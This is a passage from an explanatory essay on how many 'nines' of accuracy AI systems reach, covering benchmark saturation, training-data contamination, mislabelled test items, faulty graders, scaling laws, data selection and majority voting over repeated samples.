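CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The best accuracy was about 80% when *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* appeared in 2011. It had reached 98.4% by the time of Recht's study, and Google's Vision Transformer reached 99.5% in 2020. The error fell from 20% to 0.5% in nine years, a gain of 1.6 nines, and halved about every 20 months.

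Both tasks are much simpler than any that driving or hospital care requires. By the rule of three, a perfect score on either test set's 10,000 images would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.03%, or 3.5 nines of accuracy.

### Language benchmarks

MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, was for several years the usual test of a language model's knowledge. GPT-3 answered 44% of them correctly in 2020, and GPT-4 answered 86% in 2023.

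GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, at graduate level in biology, chemistry and physics. According to Codesota, people with a doctorate in the field score about 65% and experts in other fields score 34%. GPT-4 scored about 39% in 2023. By December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 93.2%, according to There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* table. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 96.0% for its new model.

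SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix a described fault in a real open-source project by writing a code change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o in August 2024. The highest score in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* table is 87.6%, which Claude Opus 4.7 reached in April 2026.

Humanity's Last Exam contains about 2,500 questions that academics wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. No model reached 10% when the exam appeared in January 2025. With tools such as web search allowed, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, according to OpenAI's September 2026 table.

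FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of about 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then solved 13% in a single run (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on a corrected set of problems.

| Benchmark | First error | Latest error | Nines gained | Time per halving |
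|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 | 28.2% (2010) | 2.25% (2017) | 1.1 | 23 months |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 43.5% (2012) | 9.0% (2022) | 0.7 | about 4 years |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% (2011) | 0.5% (2020) | 1.6 | 20 months |
| MMLU | 56% (2020) | 14% (2023) | 0.6 | 15 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 61% (2023) | 4.0% (2026) | 1.2 | 9 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.8% (2024) | 12.4% (2026) | 0.7 | 8 months |
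| Humanity's Last Exam | over 90% (2025) | 35% (2026) | 0.4 | 15 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 95% (2025) | 2.4% (2026) | 1.6 | under 3 months |

The halving times are averages, and the errors fell unevenly. On FrontierMath, the share of problems solved rose from 5% to 38% in eight months, but this only reduced the error from 95% to 62%, which is less than one halving. The error then halved nearly five more times in the next six months. Part of that fall may come from the corrections, because a problem with a wrong reference answer counts as a failure even when the model solves it.

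Test conditions also affect the scores. The same models scored significantly higher on *SWE-bench Verified* after Epoch AI gave them better software tools and more room to work in February 2026. Most of the latest figures come from the developers themselves. This may matter less than it seems, because Epoch AI found that most of the developers' GPQA scores from 2023 to 2025 closely matched those from its own runs.

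The small number of questions is a bigger problem. A score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond means 8 wrong answers out of 198, and even a perfect score would only show that the error rate is probably below 1.5%. On FrontierMath, 97.6% means 1 unsolved problem out of about 40. The 95% upper bound on that error rate is about 11%, so the score does not firmly establish even 90% accuracy.

### Why the record stops before the third nine

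Researchers use benchmarks mainly to rank models. Once the best models all score about 97%, a few lucky answers can change their ranking, so researchers write harder questions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making new benchmarks hard enough that the best models score between 0.1% and 10%, and it considers a benchmark obsolete if they start at 80%.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how often language benchmarks stop separating the best models, which they call saturation. For each of 60 benchmarks they took the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divided it by the gap's standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary by chance. If the result is R, their saturation index is

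exp(−R²),

which approaches 1 as the scores bunch together. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60, which they count as high. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more test items less so.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar's team accounted for benchmark size. They used the square root of the number of items, instead of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. If the best and fifth-best models score 91% and 90% on 10,000 items, this method gives a saturation index of 0.94 (very high), while the actual number of items gives 0.003 (very low). The two methods rank the benchmarks similarly but place only 18% of them in the same one of five saturation bands. A high index also does not mean that models have mastered the task, because they can bunch together at a low score.

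Many of the tests in the table above have already fallen out of regular use. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, as "legacy evaluations". None of the five language benchmarks appears among the launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra that the blogger Zvi listed in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That month, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a replacement built from tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. The best model scores only 12% on it.

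The lack of a benchmark result at three nines (99.9% accuracy) is therefore weak evidence that networks cannot reach that level. With good enough labels, ImageNet's 100,000 test images could have shown an error rate as low as 0.003% (4.5 nines), but the contest ended at about 2.2% (1.65 nines). To demonstrate high reliability, researchers would need to keep testing models on an ordinary task long after it became easy for them, with far more items than are needed to rank the models.

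### New pictures of the same things

Even a small change in the inputs can raise the error rate. Recht and colleagues tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They took photographs from the same sources as the original creators and gave the people who checked the labels the same instructions. For ImageNet, they also used photographs from a similar period.

Every model did worse on the new test images. The best ImageNet model's top-1 error rose from 17% to 28% and its top-5 error from 4% to 10%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a loss of almost half a nine of reliability.

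Chance cannot explain this, since 10,000 new ImageNet pictures give a margin of only about one percentage point. Another suspect was overfitting: after years of adjusting models to score well on the same test images, researchers might have built models that did well only on those. If so, newer models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. On ImageNet, the results lie close to the line

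new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

If the linear trend held all the way to a perfect score on the old images, a model with that score would still get about 9% of the new ones wrong. Recht and colleagues think their images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, models scored almost exactly as they had on the old images. So details in how people choose test images can more than double an error rate, even when they are trying to copy the original method.

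Bigger changes to the test images cause more errors. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other defects to ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, a standard network, gets about 24% of the clean images wrong and roughly 60% of the damaged ones. ImageNet's organisers had seen a hint of this weakness in 2014, when they found that photo filters had altered 13% of the images that GoogLeNet got wrong but only one of those that the human annotator got wrong.

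### Answers in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model can then answer correctly from memory but fail on a similar question it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gave contamination and faulty tests as reasons for dropping that benchmark, on which the best score was then 80.9%.

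One way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer couldn't have seen. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, has public and private parts. The software company Morph reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scores 61.5% on the public part and 51.5% on the private part. The gap could be due to contamination or to harder private tasks.

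OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, with their solutions, so the benchmark seemed especially at risk of contamination. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI. The difference is not statistically significant, and contamination would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

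Researchers can also write new questions after training has ended. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen these vulnerabilities before, so it built a second version from ones discovered between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. Still, Astra's perfect score on the first version was a poor guide to its performance on the second, where it failed on 61% of cases.

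Keeping a benchmark's questions secret may not keep it useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, although only four of the 60 they studied were private.

### Serious and trivial errors count the same

ImageNet's scoring counts mistaking one breed of terrier for another the same as mistaking a dog for a lorry. An average error rate can also hide categories on which a network does very badly. The network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had a lower overall error rate than the human's 5.1%, but its error rate on letter openers was 49%.

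Programming benchmarks miss a different kind of failure, in which code passes the tests but would be rejected by maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and they would have rejected many of them. The benchmark's tasks are also mostly small. Epoch AI notes that about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

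## Wrong labels and disagreeing experts as limits on measurable error

A benchmark counts a network as wrong whenever its answer differs from the reference answer, or label. People sometimes write wrong labels, so some of those "errors" are correct answers. The share of wrong labels, known as label noise, limits how low an error rate the benchmark can measure.

### The lowest error a test can show

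Take a test with two possible answers, and let e be the network's true error rate and h the share of wrong labels. The network appears to fail when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong. If both are wrong they agree, and the test records a success. When the two kinds of mistake are independent,

observed error = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)h.

A perfect network therefore has an observed error of h. If 3.3% of the labels are wrong, a network with a true error rate of 0.1% appears to err 3.4% of the time, so it appears to have 1.5 nines of accuracy instead of three. A network with a true error rate of 0.01% would appear to err 3.3% of the time.

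Anyone who knows h can calculate the true error, e = (observed error − h)/(1 − 2h). But they would need to know h very precisely to detect a true error of 0.1%. An auditor would have to re-check a random sample of about 350,000 labels to estimate h with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If the training and test labels share systematic mistakes, a network can learn to repeat them, and its observed error can then fall below h.

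### Ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how often labels are wrong in ten widely used sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have been very expensive, so they used networks to find suspicious ones. For each example, a network that had not trained on it gave a probability for every possible label. They flagged examples where the official label scored much lower than some other label. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of the flagged examples for the two largest sets. An official label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

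The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors. The resulting label error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (quick sketches) and averaged at least 3.3%. On small pictures, the best networks' error rates are close to the share of doubtful labels. The network that misread 23 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits was tested on a set with at least 15 doubtful labels. On CIFAR-10, the best network's error rate is 0.5%, and 0.54% of the labels are doubtful.

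ImageNet's 5.8% error rate counts only wrong labels among images that the software had flagged. To see what the software had missed, experts reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged images, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the online workers' 5 seconds. They rejected the label on 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ImageNet's true error rate is closer to 20%.

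Many of these "errors" come from photographs with more than one correct label. In the unflagged group, the experts preferred the software's suggestion for 3.2% of images and accepted both labels for 9.1%. Tsipras and colleagues had already relabelled the same images to allow several correct labels per photograph.

Correcting the labels did not change which models looked best overall, but on the mislabelled images alone, the ranking of 34 ImageNet models nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th under the corrected labels, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. This may be because large networks had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes, or because the corrected labels were drawn from the output of ResNet-50, a network related to ResNet-18. The researchers calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the whole test if mislabelled images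 made up 9% of it instead of 2.9%.

### Faulty questions and faulty graders

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, two correct options or missing information. One question refers to "equation 16" without giving the equation. Faulty questions could therefore account for nearly half of GPT-4's 14% error rate on the test in 2023.

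Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions. One answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. On the sound questions alone, ten leading models scored between 86% and 93%, compared with 55% to 60% on the full set. Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to joint first. But there were only 43 sound questions, so one correct answer separated first place from fifth.

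Sometimes the question and the answer key are correct, but the automatic grader scores answers incorrectly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as scored by the testing suite HELM. About 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grading.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports the most lopsided split between benchmark errors and model errors. Auditors examined 152 cases from three physics benchmarks and judged the benchmark or its grader to be at fault in 148 and the model in four. After they removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, scores rose by an average of 46 percentage points, to between 85% and 95%.

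On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the same corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47% to 79%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports a smaller average gain, 7 to 10 points, for eight models on the whole exam. Some of the 35% error that remained on the exam in September 2026 is therefore probably due to mistakes in the exam itself.

### Recent audits of maths, coding and agent benchmarks

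Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. If each of those faults would have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4 was 62%.

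SWE-bench Verified gets its name from a check in which three engineers reviewed every task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, covering 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those reviewed and 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", so any solution that used another name failed.

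If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, so if it attempted all 500 tasks, it must have passed at least 20 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed the missing details or been trained on the solutions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers thought almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included an unstated parameter and the software release that introduced it.

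OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

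Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, which tests AI agents on simulated customer service. On the other 26 tasks, agents were much more accurate, and their confidence matched their results better. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

The table gives the nines that a perfect system would appear to have if every faulty item counted against it.

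| Benchmark | Faulty items | Apparent nines of a perfect system |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 6% to 20% | 1.2 to 0.7 |
| MMLU | 6.5% | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | at least 16% | 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | about 30% | 0.5 |
| FrontierMath | 42% | 0.4 |
| τ-bench, airline | 48% | 0.3 |

### The failures that remain

When a model reaches about 95% on a benchmark, researchers often attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and move on. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

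Bad questions caused more than half of the models' apparent errors on 8 of the 14 text benchmarks. They caused 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and about half on GSM8K. On Winograd, which asks what a pronoun refers to, they caused only 10%, so about 90% of the apparent errors there were real.

Almost all of the 24 models still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic. The best, OpenAI's o1 at its high setting, got 13 of the 2,752 cleaned text questions wrong, an error rate of 0.47%, or 2.3 nines. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. But even a perfect score on 2,752 questions would only put an upper bound of 0.11% on the error rate, just short of three nines.

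Some failures followed a pattern. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that had no remainder. For example, it worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then answered 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

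Removing ambiguous questions from a test makes the remaining errors easier to interpret, but it also makes the test less like real use. People often ask chatbots ambiguous questions, and a model that misreads one and answers confidently can do harm.

### When experts disagree

Some labels cannot be corrected because competent people disagree about them. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that the online workers rejected, only 1,428 had a clear replacement. For the rest, the workers saw both suggested objects in 597 images, saw neither in 293, and reached no majority on 598. Experts did not agree much more often; working separately, they gave the same answer for 77% of the images they reviewed and had to settle the rest by discussion.

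Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. If two people each flag 10% of questions at random, they will agree on 82% of them by luck. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When Gema and colleagues compared annotators' judgements of whether an MMLU question was faulty, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. Some questions had no settled answer. For example, two reputable sources gave conflicting evidence on a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013.

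In medicine, researchers often take the majority opinion of several doctors as the correct answer, which can hide disagreement among them. Suppose radiologists all agree on 900 of 1,000 scans, but on the other 100 each radiologist independently has a 60% chance of saying "cancer". A panel of three that labels each scan by majority vote would say "cancer" on about 65% of the difficult scans, and a second, equally good panel would contradict it on about 46 of them. Judged against the first panel's labels, the second would appear to have an error rate of 4.6% over all 1,000 scans, even though it is just as accurate.

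A program could do better by labelling every difficult scan "cancer". It would match the first panel on 65 of them, giving an apparent error rate of 3.5%, the lowest expected rate any program could achieve against those labels. The program would appear to beat the doctors without being any better at identifying which patients are ill. A majority label also doesn't show whether the vote was 2–1 or unanimous, so readers can't tell how many of the "errors" were on scans that divided the experts. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong if all three doctors miss the same tumour.

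### Better reference answers

The most direct remedy is to have experts discuss the cases they disagree on, but this is slow, and the experts can still make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their relabelled maths questions with the MMLU experts' versions and found one difference, where an MMLU expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Later evidence can sometimes settle a disagreement between experts. A biopsy may show whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, and doctors can follow patients who seemed healthy to see whether a missed tumour appears.

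For computer tasks, a program can check the result directly. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents edit office documents, compared its checking programs with human judgement on 128 decisions. The programs agreed with the human judgement on 122, wrongly passed three results and wrongly failed three, an error rate of 4.7%. In a second test, the researchers introduced 180 faults into documents, and the programs caught 174. The programs' mistakes limit the reliability that the benchmark can measure to about 1.3 nines.

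### Checking only the failures

Most of these audits start with answers that the benchmark marked wrong, because faulty labels are easiest to find there. This biases the corrected error rate downwards, because such an audit can reclassify failures as successes but cannot find wrong answers that were marked correct.

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and its answer key is wrong on 500 of them. A model gives 400 wrong answers, and 200 of these match the key's errors, perhaps because the key was in its training data. The test records 500 failures, of which 200 are real mistakes and 300 are correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the key. An auditor who re-checks only the failures clears those 300 and reports an error rate of 2%. The true rate is 4%, because the audit misses the 200 wrong answers that matched the key.

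The SWE-bench audits show that false passes are a practical problem. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. OpenAI's engineers later judged that lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

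Auditors can correct for this by also checking a sample of the answers or labels that nobody suspected were wrong, as Northcutt's experts did for ImageNet. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this check to a method that flags a question when stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to be marked wrong on it. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Even 3% is far too high for a test meant to measure 99.9% reliability. By the rule of three, to show that fewer than one pass in 1,000 is false, an auditor must re-check about 3,000 randomly chosen passes and find no mistakes.

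## How error falls with more data, larger models and repeated sampling

Correcting a test's labels makes a model's error rate easier to measure but does not lower it. To lower it, developers mostly train on more data, build larger models, or ask a model the same question several times and combine the answers. Researchers have measured how much each method helps, and their results show roughly how much more data, model size or repeated sampling it takes to cut the error rate tenfold.

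### The power law

When researchers train the same kind of network on more and more data, its error usually follows a power law:

error = E + c × N^(−a).

Here N is the number of training examples and c is a constant for the task. The scaling exponent a determines how quickly error falls. E is the irreducible error, which remains however much data the network gets. If E is small enough to ignore, one more nine takes

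10^(1/a)

times as much data. That is 100 times for a = 0.5, about 2,150 times for a = 0.3 and 10 billion times for a = 0.1.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured the exponent in four fields in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut each training set into portions, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best network size for each. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processor time.

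| Task | What the error counts | Exponent a | Data to halve it | Data to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 | wrong images | 0.488 | 4 times | 110 times |
| ImageNet, top-1 | wrong images | 0.309 | 9 times | 1,700 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| Translation | wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times | 65 million times |
| Predicting the next word | loss (explained below) | 0.066 | about 40,000 times | over 10¹⁵ times |

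The last two columns are calculated from the exponents, assuming that E is zero. The full speech training set was 11,940 hours of recordings, so cutting the error rate tenfold would take about 26 million hours (roughly 3,000 years).

These estimates of the data needed to gain a nine extrapolate far beyond the measured range. On ImageNet, networks did little better than guessing until they had about 25 images per category, and the largest training subset had 800. The power law therefore covers a 32-fold range of data, over which top-1 error fell by a factor of about 3, or half a nine.

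Better network designs lowered the error at every amount of data but did not make it fall faster as data increased. A design that halves the error adds 0.3 nines, but gaining another nine, a tenfold reduction in error, still requires 1,700 times as much data.

The network also has to grow with the data. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

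Even a small irreducible error greatly increases the amount of data needed. Suppose a = 0.5 and E = 0.5%. To get from 10% error to 1%, the part that data can remove must fall from 9.5% to 0.5%, which takes 361 times the data instead of 100. No amount of data would then achieve the next nine, an error of 0.1%, because that is below E. Hestness and colleagues did not reach this limit on real tasks, but they expected most to have one, partly because of wrong labels. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) later estimated a floor of 1.1% for networks reading photographed house numbers, which would keep their accuracy just below two nines (99%).

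### Loss and task error in language models

Most scaling laws for language models predict loss instead of the share of wrong answers. Loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions, but it can never reach zero because most sentences could continue in several ways.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss falls as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of text and 0.050 for computation. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the computation cuts it by about 11%.

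Kaplan's team concluded that developers with more computing power should spend most of it on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is now the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, they trained over 400 models. They found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the disagreement to Kaplan's use of models that had not finished training, which made large models trained briefly look better than they were.

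Hoffmann's team tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same amount of computation as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla trained on about four times as much text. Its error on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, was 32.4%, compared with Gopher's 40.0%, a gain of 0.09 nines.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to another collection of web text and gets 0.353 for both exponents. By that fit, a model of Chinchilla's size has a loss of about 2.03, of which 1.87 is irreducible. Cutting the remaining 0.16 by 90% would take about 685 times as many parameters and as much text, and so about 470,000 times as much computation, but would lower the total loss by only 7%.

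A 7% fall in loss could mean a large improvement on some tasks and almost none on others. Loss averages over every token, including many where the exact word hardly matters, while a task may depend on a single number or name. A loss exponent therefore cannot predict how much scaling would cut errors tenfold on a medical or legal task. That requires measuring errors on the task itself, as Hestness's team did for images and speech. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) also does this for image classification, modelling error as a joint function of data and network size.

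The loss formula is also unreliable far outside the range of its data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the formula to small training runs and tests it on runs that use up to 50 times as much computation. The predictions got worse as the gap grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of experiments because different conditions can give different slopes.

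### Why rare cases make progress slow

Classical statistics predicts exponents of 0.5 or 1, so it doesn't explain the much smaller ones in these experiments. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why language models' loss follows a power law. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives a simple model in which rare cases produce the power law.

Hutter's learner only memorises. It answers correctly if it has met a case before and fails otherwise. If case i turns up with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

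Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ,

the chance that a case comes next, multiplied by the chance that it has never come before, added up over all cases.

If there are 1,000 equally common cases, the error is about e^(−n/1000). Each nine then costs the same number of extra examples, about 2,300. But real data often has a few very common cases and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common case is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), a pattern known as Zipf's law. The error then falls as a power law with exponent

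α / (1 + α).

When α = 1, the exponent is 0.5 and each additional nine of reliability requires 100 times as much data. When α = 0.1, the tail is much heavier, the exponent is 0.09, and each nine requires 100 billion times as much. After a million examples, the learner has seen nearly every case more common than one in a million, so its remaining errors are mostly on rarer ones. Most new examples repeat cases it has already learned, so they don't reduce its error.

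Hutter says he has no evidence that his results carry over to real networks, which generalise and so can often handle cases they have never seen. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) gives some support, at least for artificial data in which simple parts combine into larger ones by fixed rules. When the frequencies of these rules follow Zipf's law, a network's classification error eventually falls with the same exponent as in Hutter's results. In next-token prediction, however, the frequencies do not change the long-run exponent. Rare cases may therefore explain slow progress in classification but not in language modelling.

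### Choosing the data

Sorscher and colleagues estimate that reducing error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much randomly chosen data. They ask whether careful selection could achieve the same reduction with a few extra examples. If most new examples teach a network little, developers can try to keep only the useful ones.

A perceptron, the simplest neural network, learns a straight boundary between two classes. Examples close to the boundary are hard and informative, while those far away are mostly redundant. When the training examples are chosen at random, the error falls in inverse proportion to their number. If the developer keeps only the hardest examples, and keeps a smaller share of them as the pool grows, the error falls exponentially with the number kept. With a small pool, keeping the easy examples works better.

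The method also needs an accurate ranking of difficulty. In the theory, if the ranking is modestly wrong (a boundary tilted by 10 degrees), discarding more than about three quarters of a large pool brings no further benefit. With a tilt of 20 degrees, the limit is about half. Beyond these limits, error again falls as a power law.

Real networks trained on selected images also beat the power law over the range the team tested. But on ImageNet most ranking methods did badly, and the best ones could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. At the top-1 exponent of 0.309, getting the same result from 80% of the data is equivalent to a gain of 0.03 nines. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example generally fail when developers keep 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat the power law.

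Selection also saves less than it appears to, because someone still has to collect the full pool of data. A car company that keeps only the unusual scenes from a million hours of driving spends far less on labelling and training, but it still has to drive the million hours, and it cannot select a kind of accident that never occurred in them.

### Is every nine the same amount of work?

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI development at Tesla, calls the process of making products dependable a "march of nines". In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel quotes him as saying, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." Rabanser and colleagues similarly suspect that improving an AI agent's reliability from 90% to 99% is about as hard as improving it from 99% to 99.9%.

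Under a power law, each additional nine of accuracy takes many times more training data than the one before. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples (a = 0.5), a network that reaches 90% accuracy with 1,000 examples needs 100,000 for 99%, 10 million for 99.9% and a billion for 99.99%, which is 100 times more data at each step. Each nine also takes ten times as much testing and leaves fewer failures to learn from.

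The claim fits better when progress is measured in calendar time. The winning top-5 error on ImageNet halved about every 23 months, both before and after 2014. At that pace, each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in error, takes a little over six years. But researchers' computing power also grew rapidly over that period. If resources multiply by a constant factor each year and error follows a power law in those resources, nines arrive at regular intervals even though each one requires far more resources than the last.

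Engineering effort is a third possible meaning, and probably the closest to what Karpathy had in mind. Mungel's advice includes checking every output against fixed rules and sending risky actions to a person for approval. One such check can remove a whole class of failures, and no scaling law describes how much work that takes. Neither Mungel nor Karpathy reports measuring this effort.

Rabanser and colleagues present their version as an expectation and use it to argue against extending the recent trend in a straight line, which would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. Their reliability score also differs from an error rate, because it includes how consistent an agent is and how well it detects its own errors. Larger models did better on some of these measures but were sometimes less consistent from run to run. Some parts of reliability may therefore not improve with scale,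 however much is added.

### Voting over repeated samples

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one requires no further training, and under the right conditions the error falls exponentially with the number of samples.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and each sample is independent. A vote of three is wrong when at least two samples are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With more samples the error falls quickly:

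| Samples | Error, independent mistakes | Error, 1% of questions always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.06% |

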